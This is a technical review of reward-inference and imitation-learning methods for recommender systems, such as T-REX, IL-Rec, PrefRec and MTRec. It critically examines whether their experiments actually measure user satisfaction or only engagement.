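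Scoring every step would take a lot of work, so Wu and colleagues train a classifier to predict the missing scores. Their method, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), then runs ordinary adversarial imitation with each demonstrated step weighted by r(x)/α. They tested it on simulated robots, with a third of the data from an optimal policy and scores on 20% of the steps. It beat unweighted imitation of the same data by a wide margin on most of the tasks.

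Wu and colleagues argue that scoring a demonstration is easier than giving one, since a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to play well. This advantage is smaller in recommendation, because an onlooker can see that a viewer finished a film but not whether she was glad she did.

Their experiments didn't use human labellers either, but took the scores from a classifier trained beforehand on the demonstration data. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) later ran 2IWIL for comparison without confidence scores, using the demonstrator's normalised reward instead. That is fine for a benchmark, but a recommender with the true reward wouldn't need to infer one.

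### Learning from rankings

Weighting can at best recover the optimal part of the log, so it doesn't help if every demonstration is poor. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tackled that case with T-REX. It needs a ranking of whole demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network gives each situation a reward, and the rewards along a demonstration add up to a total R. The probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is

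P(j better than i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the rankings it was shown. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, whereas T-REX searches for one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If taxi routes with fewer hard left turns always rank higher, the inferred reward can favour a route with none, even if no driver took it. A ranking also rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, which Ziebart and colleagues had named as a source of ambiguity.

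Brown and colleagues tried this on eight Atari games, using twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained players and hiding the score from the reward network. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, the resulting policy averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best demonstration.

In the eighth game, Hero, the policy scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the inferred reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won, although the policy still did slightly better than its demonstrations. In Q\*bert, the policy scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues found that the inferred reward for Q\*bert matched the real score poorly, so this success was partly luck. A recommender's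 designers would find it harder to tell a lucky trick from a harmful one, because they have no real score to check afterwards.

The rankings don't have to be perfect. Crowd workers who compared videos of the games agreed with the true scores in only 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. *TROFI* (2025) applies the same ranking method to fixed datasets, which is closer to a recommender's situation. Someone still has to rank a subset of the recorded trajectories, though.

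*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for humans to rank demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then generates new demonstrations from that policy with increasing rates of random actions. D-REX assumes that more randomness means worse performance, so it ranks the new demonstrations from least to most random. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking.

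They also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the inferred reward in any situation, and ε_Φ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the best policy's. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, so a perfect score is 10. If the error is up to 0.05 per step and ε_Φ is zero, the demonstrator must fall more than 1 point short of the best possible return for the condition to hold. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one. But nobody can check the condition for a real feed, because both sides depend on the true reward.

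D-REX's weak point is its assumption that performance falls steadily as noise is added. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex domains, and proposes inferring levels of expertise from the mixed data instead. Recommendation may well be such a domain. If an old recommender showed a viewer only clickbait, adding some random videos could improve her feed. D-REX would still rank the pure clickbait first and learn that clickbait is rewarding. This confuses exposure with quality, as the density ratio does.

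### A language model as the demonstrator

Recommendation systems have few experts to learn from. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to produce the demonstrations. The model can draw on facts from its training text, such as that two films share a director or that a game is a sequel, but it is slow to call for every recommendation and can generate false information. The paper's system, IL-Rec, uses the language model only in advance. A smaller policy learns from the recorded sessions and then makes the recommendations.

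A language model generates these sessions in four prompted roles. A planner writes a short strategy from the user's history, and an actor names an item, which the system replaces with the closest match in the catalogue. A critic rates the state of the session, and a reflector afterwards writes down what went wrong for use next time. The prompts include instructions to match the user's interests and to keep making recommendations for as long as possible, along with a warning that a dissatisfied user will leave.

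In these sessions, a world model fitted to the log simulates the user. One part is trained on recorded ratings to predict the rating a user would give an item, and another updates the user's state.

IL-Rec then trains a discriminator, as in earlier adversarial methods. Its output D(s, a) is the probability that a step came from the policy in training, so a low value means that the step looks like the language model's work. (The printed training loss lacks a minus sign. Taken literally, it would teach the discriminator to output 1 for everything.) The inferred reward is

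r(s, a) = −log D(s, a)

A step with D = 0.2 gets a reward of 1.61, and a step with D = 0.8 gets 0.22. It isn't clear how this reward is used afterwards. The policy's reinforcement learning loss relies on a critic that estimates the return, in predicted ratings, from the simulated environment. In the equations that follow, the discriminator reappears only in the weights on the demonstrations.

### Two weights for each step

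Zhang and colleagues know that the language model's sessions are flawed, so they weight every step twice. One weight uses the advantage, A(s, a), which is the return expected after showing this item minus the average return expected from the same situation. They estimate it by running sessions in the world model. The weight is

w_env = exp(A / β)

where β is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights differ. At β = 1, a step with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of about 2.72 and a step with −1 gets 0.37, so the policy imitates the better step about 7.4 times as strongly. At β = 10 the same two steps differ by a factor of only 1.22. Zhang and colleagues got their best result on one dataset at that setting, which sounds as if the weights hardly mattered, but the rewards in a session add up to dozens of points and advantages much larger than 1 may be common.

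The exponential form has theoretical support. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) cites an earlier proof that the ideal confidence in a demonstrated step is proportional to the exponential of its advantage. But the proof applies to the true advantage, and IL-Rec has only the world model's estimate.

The other weight comes from the discriminator:

w_IRL = (1/D − 1)^c

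The exponent c sets how much the discriminator's judgement counts. With an ideal discriminator, 1/D − 1 is the density ratio again, so a step can get a large weight whether or not anybody liked the item. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* describes an older method, WGAIL, that multiplies this ratio by the policy's own probability of choosing the action. The product, which IL-Rec does not use, roughly tracks how often the demonstrator chooses that action in that situation.

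The final weight combines the two:

w = w_env^m × w_IRL^(1−m)

The number m, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With m = 0.5 and c = 1, a language model recommendation that the world model rates as poor (A = −1) but that is typical of the language model (D = 0.2) gets a weight of √(0.37 × 4), or about 1.21. A good recommendation (A = +1) that looks more like the policy's own output (D = 0.8) gets √(2.72 × 0.25), or about 0.82, so the policy would imitate the poor recommendation more strongly.

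IL-Rec normalises the weights and clips extreme values. It then trains the policy on the sum of two losses, one for imitating the weighted demonstrations and one for collecting predicted ratings in the world model.

### What the Steam and Amazon tests measure

Zhang and colleagues used a log from the game platform Steam, with 6,012 users and 190,365 items, and a log of Amazon book ratings, with 3,109 users and 13,864 books. In both, ratings from 1 to 5 serve as the rewards, but the Steam ratings are calculated from how long each user played a game. They scored each policy on simulated sessions, with no real users taking part.

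On Steam, IL-Rec averaged a total reward of 78.5 per session, and the runner-up, BiLLP, averaged 69.2. BiLLP is an earlier system in which the language model makes every recommendation itself. On Amazon, IL-Rec averaged 48.2 and BiLLP averaged 42.4.

The gain came entirely from longer sessions. On Steam, IL-Rec's sessions averaged 17.5 items, compared with 15.4 for BiLLP, while its average reward per item was lower (4.48 compared with 4.50). On Amazon, its sessions were 18% longer and its reward per item was 4% lower.

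The rule for ending a session therefore matters a lot, and in these tests it is fixed. A Steam session ends when four of the last 50 items belong to the same category, and an Amazon session ends when four of the last 15 do. Otherwise, the session stops at 100 items. Zhang and colleagues treat session length as a sign of sustained engagement, but the rule doesn't depend on whether the simulated user liked anything.

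If every book belonged to just one category, a recommender that rotated through five categories would never have more than three books from one category among the last 15, so every session would reach 100 items. Even if each book got the lowest possible rating of 1, the total would be 100, more than twice IL-Rec's score. Real books often have several categories, which makes this kind of rotation harder, but the measure still rewards variety much more than it rewards good choices.

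Zhang and colleagues also removed the weights one at a time. These are the results on Steam:

| Version | Items per session | Reward per item | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 15.0 | 4.50 | 67.4 |
| Discriminator weights only | 13.2 | 4.80 | 63.4 |
| Advantage weights only | 15.7 | 4.55 | 71.4 |
| Both weights | 17.5 | 4.48 | 78.5 |
| BiLLP | 15.4 | 4.50 | 69.2 |

Without weights, the learned policy did slightly worse than BiLLP, and with the discriminator weights alone it did worse still. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations* suggests a likely reason, which is that confidence weights of this kind tend to become biased towards poor demonstrations when these are in the majority. But the evidence is inconsistent, since on Amazon the discriminator weights alone gave 40.3, slightly above the roughly 39.3 without weights.

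The version with only discriminator weights had the highest reward per item of any system tested on Steam. It lost because its sessions were short, which under this rule means it repeated categories. A reader who cares about how much people like each recommendation could reasonably call it the best version. Oddly, the discriminator weights hurt on their own but add seven points when combined with the advantage weights. Perhaps they help once the advantage weights have reduced the influence of the worst steps, but Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

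The choice of language model made a much bigger difference than the whole weighting scheme, which had added about 11 points. On Steam, the total was 128.3 with demonstrations from GPT-4 and 78.5 with those from GPT-3.5, which matches the main results. On Amazon, the total with the small Llama 2 model was 40.5, below BiLLP's. At least in this simulator, improving the demonstrations seems to help more than finding better ways to sort bad ones.

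### The circularity of quality weights

The advantage weights depend on a model that already predicts how much reward each item earns. If that model is accurate, the system already had a good estimate of what users wanted before it inferred anything. Errors in the model distort the weights, and therefore what the system learns to imitate.

Suppose the Steam simulator overrates games that people play for hundreds of hours out of habit. Demonstrations that recommend such games get large advantages, so the policy imitates them more. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the same preference, because its rewards come from the same simulator. Since both kinds of training rely on play time as evidence, their agreement does not independently confirm either one.

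The weighting can still be useful. A rating model that judges single items fairly well can be a poor guide to a whole session, and the language model's demonstrations may include sequences that the policy wouldn't have found by itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method only partly corrects the flaws in the demonstrations and that the result depends on how reliable the weights are. But the demonstrations can't correct the ratings, because the ratings determine which demonstrations count.

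2IWIL and T-REX show the same dependence more plainly, since a labeller has to know what good behaviour looks like before either method can learn it. In Atari games, everyone agrees that a higher score is better. A recommender has no such score, so its designers have to choose who or what judges the demonstrations.

### Preferences between user histories

In *PrefRec*, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) have a "teacher" compare two stretches of user history and say which is better. The reward model learns from these comparisons using the same formula as T-REX. They argue that although one video's contribution to a user's loyalty cannot be determined, anyone can see that a user who visits more and more often is doing better than one who is drifting away. They suggest that crowd workers could supply the comparisons cheaply.

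In the experiments, the teacher was a script. Xue and colleagues recorded about 100,000 users of a short-video platform over several months and sampled 20,000 pairs of histories, each 100 requests long. The script gives every session a level from 0 to 5. For visiting frequency, the level is the user's average gap between visits divided by the latest gap, rounded down. A user who usually returns after 24 hours gets level 4 for returning after 6 hours and level 0 for returning after 30. A similar formula compares session length with the user's average. The script picks the history with the higher total.

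The "human preferences" come from a formula that favors more use. Neither the formula nor a crowd worker who saw only the visit times could distinguish a viewer who has found a wonderful cookery channel from one who has started checking the app at work.

Xue and colleagues report that their method scored 1.77 for visiting frequency, against 1.14 for the best of seven other methods, and 0.42 against 0.35 for session length. They calculated these scores from the records of held-out users, giving more weight to sessions in which the new policy would probably have made the same recommendations. The scores are averages of the script's levels, so the test shows that the policy learned what the script rewards.

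The reinforcement learning methods in the comparison appear to have trained on the same learned reward. If so, the lead comes from optimising that reward better and is little evidence of whether preferences make a better reward than a hand-written one. A useful comparison would have trained a policy directly on the session levels. Xue and colleagues argue that such a reward comes too rarely to learn from, which may be true, but they don't test it.

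### Loyal users as experts

In *Stratified Expert Cloning with Adaptive Selection for User Retention*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) use no reward and instead train policies to copy the recommendations in the logs of users who return often, whom they call "experts". The method sorts the experts into levels by how often they return, trains one policy per level, and matches every other user to the level whose members resemble them most. An extra training term keeps the recommendations varied.

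These users count as experts only because they keep coming back. Some presumably return because the recommendations are good, but others have long commutes or a habit they would like to break. Recommending what they watched to other people won't reproduce a reason like a long commute. Selecting log entries because the user returned doesn't show that the recommendations caused the return.

Lin and colleagues ran several live experiments on the Chinese video app Kuaishou and its Lite version, each with more than 200 million daily users. The number of days on which people used the app rose by 0.098% on Kuaishou and 0.122% on Kuaishou Lite, adding up the gains from successive stages of the rollout. For somebody who opens the app five days a week, 0.098% is about one extra day every four years. Across the whole platform, it is over 200,000 more daily users, which is why a company would care. These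 experiments provide much stronger evidence than a simulated session, but only about retention.

In simulated tests, users returned after 1.41 days on average, against 1.50 for the best competing method, but they liked 8.9% fewer of the videos. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between immediate satisfaction and long-term retention. It could also mean that the policy brings people back to a feed they enjoy less. The simulation can't show whether this is the case, and the reported live results don't include likes.

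### Human experts

In *FEBR* (Lechiakh and Maurer, 2021), people with relevant knowledge judge the content. A doctor, for example, might browse health videos and score the ones she watches for pedagogy, accuracy, importance and entertainment. The maximum-entropy method then infers a reward from her browsing, and an expert policy is trained on that reward. When an ordinary user's interests and available videos resemble a situation an expert faced, the system recommends what the expert policy would choose in that situation.

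This is the only method here whose standard of quality doesn't come from use or ratings. It makes arbitrary choices of its own. It weights the four criteria equally, so a video can make up for inaccuracy by being entertaining. Lechiakh and Maurer assume the experts are reliable and set aside disagreement between them by training a single policy on all their sessions. That may be reasonable for vaccine safety, where doctors mostly agree, but it's hard to see who the experts would be for comedy or politics.

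The tests used ten simulated experts and 3,000 simulated user sessions. FEBR achieved the highest average quality of the five systems, with about as much total watch time as the best of the others. But the simulator assigned each video's initial quality at random, and the simulated experts judged videos only as they were programmed to. The result shows that FEBR can transfer a quality score from simulated experts to simulated users, but not that real viewers would keep watching what real doctors chose for them or be glad of those choices. Researchers would have to ask viewers whether they were glad.

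## Inferring satisfaction from users who err

Viewers seldom answer such questions, so some researchers still try to infer the answers from behaviour. They treat the user as the demonstrator, as Li, Kiseleva and colleagues did in 2019, but drop the assumption that people mostly choose what satisfies them. Instead, they describe how choices go wrong and use that description to infer people's satisfaction from their choices.

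### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. In their model, each user has an impulsive System 1, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a System 2, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. They treat System 2's preferences as what the person really wants, a judgement that usage logs could not confirm.

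Four numbers describe a feed and its user:

- The value v̄ is the average benefit of an item to System 2 while it is still interested.
- The outside value W is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- The span q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 wants another.
- The moreishness p is the probability that an item hooks System 1, so that the user goes on to the next item without deciding to.

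System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the session continues for as long as each item hooks System 1, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items bring no benefit and still cost W each, so

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the net benefit to System 2. If it would be negative, the user stays away.

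Suppose an item is worth 3, the time spent on it is worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.75. System 2 then wants four items and gains 2 from each. The table shows the effect of making the feed more moreish while everything else stays the same.

| Moreishness p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
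| 0.875 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | user stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

A company testing these changes one by one would see sessions grow from four items to eleven, while the user's benefit fell from 8 to 1. Then the user would suddenly quit, because nine extra items would take away more benefit than the four wanted ones provide. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, sessions are longest exactly when the user gains nothing.

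A company can't tell from session lengths which kind of feed it has. With q at 0.75 and p at 0.5, the average session has five items and a utility of 7. Swapping the two values keeps the average at five items but lowers the utility to 1, because the user wanted two items and got three more by impulse. The distribution of session lengths is also the same in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

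Moreishness isn't always harmful, since a gripping video can also be a better one. If an item's value rose from 3 to 3.5 as p went from 0 to 0.5, utility would rise from 8 to 9. Engagement can also mislead for reasons other than impulse. A long series of instructional videos may hold people longer than one short video that would have answered their question. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Few large video services seem to meet both conditions.

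The paper proposes asking users to tell the cases apart. People could report how long they had wanted to stay; in the swapped example, they would answer four items and two. Or a company could survey satisfaction after each session and compare the answers with session length. If q is larger than p, satisfaction eventually rises with length, and if p is larger, it eventually falls. Both checks assume that System 2 answers the survey. The paper is theoretical and doesn't try either check on real users.

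### Enrichment and temptation

The two-selves model is about when people stop. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look instead at which item people pick. Each item has an enrichment u, its real value to this user, and a temptation v, its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C) v

λ_C is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. After watching, the user gives a rating based on a similar sum with a different weight, λ_F. The options always include something outside the service, such as another app, studying or sleep.

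In the example below, λ_C is 0.25 and λ_F is 0.75, which are typical values in their simulations.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Reality show | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | – |

A recommender that relied on ratings would offer the documentary, but the user would ignore it and scroll, which gives an enrichment of 1. One that relied on clicks would offer the reality show, which gives 3. The best single offer is the popular science show, which gives 6 and is just tempting enough that the user picks it over scrolling. Offering all three would lower the enrichment to 3, because the user would pick the reality show. In most models of choice, an extra option does no harm because the user can ignore it.

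One of the three researchers recalls that the first DVD they rented from Netflix was the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which they returned unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

To separate the two quantities, the method assumes that λ_F is larger than λ_C. People reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it, so the two quantities have different weights in ratings and choices. For the reality show, the equations 0.25u + 0.75v = 7.5 and 0.75u + 0.25v = 4.5 have one solution, u = 3 and v = 9.

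But that calculation uses known weights, and a real service would have to estimate them. If it assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, it would get u = 4.5 and v = 8.5, which fit the same two scores exactly. Patterns shared across many users and items may narrow the possibilities. Anwar and colleagues prove which item to recommend once the service knows these quantities, but their theorem doesn't establish that the data determine them. The service also needs to know how enriching people's other activities are on average, which Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring with short surveys.

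In a test on 1,000 simulated users who behaved as the model describes, the method beat recommenders based on ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It still beat them when it had to estimate the hidden quantities from 25 rounds of choices and ratings.

They then tested their method on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. The data doesn't record which films people chose from, so they generated the lists of recommendations themselves and treated some rated films as outside options. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. After fitting each film's temptation, they took the fitted values as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their method performed best again, but they had already proved that it is the best strategy when the model is true and its values are known. The test provides little evidence about whether real film-watchers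 are tempted in the way the model describes.

### What return visits can reveal

A user who regrets long sessions might still come back less often. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build on this idea and infer utility from the timing of visits. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. (Seismologists could use it for earthquakes and aftershocks.) The expected rate of visits at time t is

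λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′)) ], summed over past visits t′

The base rate μ covers visits that would happen anyway. Each past visit adds an impulsive effect and a utility effect. The parameters α₁ and α₂ are the expected number of further visits each effect directly triggers, which depends on how well the session's items matched the user's impulses and goals. The parameters β₁ and β₂ set how fast the effects fade.

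The identifying assumption is that impulsive effects fade faster. With the fading rates used in the experiments, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, a moreish session with α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1 raises the visit rate by 1.7 a day immediately afterwards and by 0.07 a day later. A useful session with the two α values reversed raises it by 0.8 at first and by 0.15 a day later. Each session directly triggers half a visit on average, so the two sessions differ in the timing of return visits but not in their average number.

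Agarwal and colleagues prove that all these quantities can be recovered from enough data if the two fading rates differ and the sessions are varied enough. The proof also assumes that a session's content doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A live recommender that updates after every visit could easily violate that assumption.

The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one, and the psychological assumption equates the slow one with utility. Someone who dislikes checking a feed but does it every morning from habit would also show a slow effect. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction, and that people may keep returning even when their long-term goals are not being met. They expect the method to give better information on average than engagement does, citing evidence that utility and retention are correlated. This is more careful than treating every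 frequent visitor as an expert, as Lin and colleagues did.

All the tests used synthetic data from the same model. The estimates of what the user found useful and what merely hooked them were very poor when the fading rates were equal, but became accurate when the impulsive effect faded about four times as fast. That experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The paper suggests pooling data from similar users, which would help if a company could identify those users before knowing what they valued.

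In the simulation, recommending by inferred utility reached the highest possible score, 0.5. Recommending by engagement fell to almost half that score once impulses and goals conflicted even slightly. The size of this gap depends on the simulation's definition of engagement as an equal mix of impulse and utility.

### MTRec's mental reward

Ratings and long visit histories are often unavailable. *MTRec* (2025), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and three universities, tries to infer satisfaction from a record of positive and negative responses alone. Its main example is a reader who clicks on a news story because of the headline and then feels uncomfortable with the article. A click-based recommender counts the click as a success. *MTRec* aims to estimate the reader's "mental reward", the private feeling that follows each response.

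They treat the user as the agent in the decision process, whereas Liu and colleagues treated the old recommender as the agent. The state s is the user's history plus the item on display. The action a is the user's response, which the paper simplifies to positive or negative, such as click or skip. After each response, the user gets a mental reward r(s, a) and the recommender shows another item. They assume that this reward influences what the user does next, so a reader who disliked a story will probably avoid similar ones. They also assume that users act to collect as much reward as they can over time.

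The method for recovering the reward builds on IQ-Learn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that needs only recorded data. It first fits a function Q(s, a), the value of a response including everything that follows from it. In the two-response case, Q gives the probability of a click:

P(click) = exp Q(s, click) / (exp Q(s, click) + exp Q(s, skip))

The logarithm of the denominator is V(s), the overall value of being in that situation. Subtracting the value of the next situation, s′, leaves the reward for the response itself:

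r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ V(s′)

At the paper's settings, and leaving the quantiles aside for now, training looks for the Q that maximises

average of [Q(s, a) − V(s)] − ½ × average of [Q(s, a) − V(s′)]²

Q(s, a) − V(s) is the log-probability of the user's actual response, which ordinary click predictors also maximise. The squared term keeps the implied rewards small. (It should contain γ, which the printed version omits.) Without this penalty, adding the same amount to both Q values in a situation would change the rewards but not the predicted clicks. The penalty therefore partly determines what the method reports as satisfaction. This problem is to be expected from general results on what behaviour can reveal.

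### Ten quantiles

The same story might please a reader on Sunday and annoy her on Monday, so *MTRec* is designed to learn a distribution of rewards for each response, not a single number. Its network outputs ten values of Q for each response, intended as quantiles, and averages them. A quantile is a cut-off point in a distribution. For example, a train's delay exceeds its 90% quantile one time in ten.

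The usual way to learn a quantile is to minimize the pinball loss, which penalizes guesses that are too low and too high by different amounts. For the 90% quantile, it penalizes a guess that is a minute too low nine times as much as one that is a minute too high. Minimizing the loss therefore leads to a guess that is higher than nine in ten outcomes.

This works because errors can go in either direction, but in the algorithm as printed they can't. The team apply the loss to the logarithm of a probability, which is always negative, and to a squared penalty, which is never negative. The unequal weights then only change how much each part counts. At the 10% level, predicting the click counts nine times as much as keeping rewards small, and at the 90% level the reverse is true. The ten outputs would therefore differ because each uses a different penalty weight, whether or not the reader's satisfaction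 varies. Averaging ten such models may still improve predictions, as averaging often does.

### The alignment loss

The mental reward then helps to train an ordinary recommender. Let F be the recommender's predicted probability of a click. Its usual loss rewards accurate predictions, and *MTRec* adds an alignment loss, weighted by a number κ (kappa):

alignment loss = −average of [ r(s, click) × F + r(s, skip) × (1 − F) ]

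This pushes F up if clicking has the higher mental reward and down if skipping does. Suppose readers click on a certain headline half the time, and the inferred rewards are 0.2 for clicking and 0.5 for skipping. With κ = 0.2, the value the team used in its simulated shop, the prediction settles at about 48.5% instead of 50%, so the headline drops slightly in the ranking. For a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, the team adds κ times the mental reward to the existing reward.

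Only the difference between the two rewards affects this training. Calculating it requires the value of the next situation after a click and after a skip, but the log records only the situation that followed the user's actual response. The paper doesn't explain how it fills in the missing value. If it uses the logged situation for both, V(s′) cancels out, and the difference is Q(s, click) − Q(s, skip), which is the log odds of a click. The recommender would then be learning from another click predictor.

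### Can it detect a regretted click?

The method assumes that users maximise their satisfaction, which is hard to reconcile with its motivation. On that assumption, a headline that attracts many clicks must be satisfying, and the formula for P(click) gives it a high Q. A repeated error therefore looks like a preference, as it does in the maximum-entropy method.

On a more charitable reading, readers may maximise the satisfaction they expect, but a headline can deceive them. Their clicks then show what they expected, and any disappointment appears later, when they avoid similar stories. This fits the team's assumption about what users do next, but applying the formula to this evidence can give the wrong result.

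Take two headlines, each clicked 73% of the time, and set the value of skipping to 0 throughout. Both clicks have a Q of 1. The first story is good, and the reader clicks on 73% of similar items afterwards, so the next situation has a value V of 1.31. The second is clickbait, and she clicks on only 27% of similar items afterwards, so V is 0.31. With γ = 0.9, the inferred rewards are

good story: 1 − 0.9 × 1.31 = −0.18

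clickbait: 1 − 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.72

The clickbait gets the higher inferred reward. The calculation assumes that the reader foresaw the letdown and clicked anyway, which implies that the click itself was very enjoyable. A different value for skipping could change the result, and in the full method the penalty determines that value. But nothing in the method ensures that disappointment lowers the reward. For that, it would need to account for how people misjudge what they are about to see, and for people who are still learning their own tastes.

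### The Amazon and Taobao results

The team added their method to eight existing recommenders and tested them on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. AUC, the chance that a model scores a positive example above a negative one, rose in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.0003 and 0.0146. The other measure, NCIS, rose much more. For the recommender DeepFM on the book data, it went from 2.31 to 3.79, but a version of the method without quantiles also reached 3.73.

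NCIS is meant to estimate how well a model would do live. It averages the lengths of users' recorded histories, weighting each by the product of the click probabilities that the model assigns along it. A model can raise this score by predicting higher click probabilities overall. Suppose one history has five items and another has twenty. Ignoring NCIS's cap on weights, a model that gives every item a probability of 0.90 scores 7.6, and one that gives every item 0.95 scores 9.7, though neither ranks any item above another. The alignment loss raises predicted click probabilities wherever clicking has the higher inferred reward, so it could raise NCIS in this way without much effect on the ranking. That would fit the pattern of large gains in NCIS and small ones in AUC, although the published figures can't confirm it.

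The task in this test was to predict whether a user would review an item, and a written review counted as the "click". The paper does not mention using the star rating, so a one-star review would count as a positive response.

*MTRec* also reports results from Virtual Taobao, the simulated shop that Chen and colleagues used for InvRec. Adding the mental reward to the training of two standard reinforcement learning methods raised the click rate from 0.54 to 0.68 for proximal policy optimisation and from 0.71 to 0.91 for soft actor-critic.

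These gains are large, but they are only in clicks. The team learned the mental reward from 100,000 "expert" sessions, defined as those with a click rate above 0.5. The inferred reward therefore describes sessions with many clicks, and it helped two recommenders get more clicks. The comparison would be fairer if the versions without a mental reward could also have learned from those sessions, for example by imitating them first. Because the simulated shoppers' own reward was based on clicks, the experiment couldn't have detected a recommender that got more clicks but left people less happy.

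### Seven per cent more viewing time

The team then ran a live test on a short-video service with tens of millions of daily users. They added the alignment loss to the existing recommender, which learned from clicks. Over seven days, average viewing time rose by about 7%, a large improvement for a service of that size.

The paper presents the longer viewing time as evidence that the recommendations got better. It may well be, since people who click on a misleading title often leave within seconds, and a feed with fewer such titles should keep them viewing for longer. But a recommender trained directly on viewing time might have achieved the same increase, and the paper doesn't report a comparison with one.

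Viewing time is also a measure of engagement, and the method was supposed to infer the satisfaction underlying such measures. In the two-selves model, the feed with an average session of five items has a utility of 7. Making sessions 7% longer by raising q, so that people want more items, increases utility to 7.7. Making them 7% longer by raising p, so that people find it harder to stop, reduces utility to 6.65. The live test can't distinguish these cases.

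*MTRec* acknowledges having no ground-truth record of users' satisfaction and looks for indirect support instead. On the book data, the average mental reward fell over the first ten steps of users' histories, which the paper attributes to people getting tired as they use the recommender. Fatigue seems an unlikely explanation, because each step in that dataset is a product review and the reviews span 18 years, so two steps may be months apart.

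They also found that many of the responses users actually gave had low inferred rewards, and they interpret these responses as actions that didn't match people's real preferences. That may be true of some of them, but any model that predicts click probabilities will give low scores to some clicks that happened, simply because they were unlikely. The penalty in training also pushes the rewards for recorded responses towards zero.

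### Taking the history at face value

*GraphRAG-IRL* treats films that a user rated 4 or higher, or short videos that a user clicked on, as expert demonstrations, and does not look for hidden regret. Its reward model scores each candidate, turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the maximum-entropy method, and is trained to give the user's next positive item a high probability. According to the paper, this training objective is equivalent to a standard loss for ranking a list. With a linear reward, the model did no better than logistic regression, a basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. On a common ranking measure, the two scored 0.222 and 0.223 for films and 0.300 and 0.301 for videos. A neural network reward raised the scores to 0.237 for films and 0.336 for videos.

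Excluding films with low ratings is a sensible guard against regretted choices, because the ratings reflect what people thought after watching. For the videos, a click counted as positive, although the dataset also recorded long views and likes. The test measured how highly the model ranked the next positive item among 99 random ones, which is a measure of prediction, the same thing the model was trained to do. *MTRec* has a more ambitious aim, but its Amazon tests measure much the same thing.

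### What would count as validation

The Amazon data allowed a basic check of the mental reward, because the reviews come with star ratings. If the mental reward measures satisfaction, books that people gave one star should get lower rewards than books they gave five. The ratings would have to stay out of training, and an ordinary click predictor should be tested the same way. If its probabilities sorted the books equally well, the mental reward would be no better than predicted clicks as a measure of satisfaction.

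A video service could ask a random sample of viewers whether they were glad they had watched a video. The most informative cases would be pairs of videos with equal click rates but different answers. A click predictor can't separate such a pair, so a method that usually ranked the more satisfying video higher would be capturing something that clicks alone don't show. A live trial could then use the answers as its main outcome, along with how long people had meant to stay.

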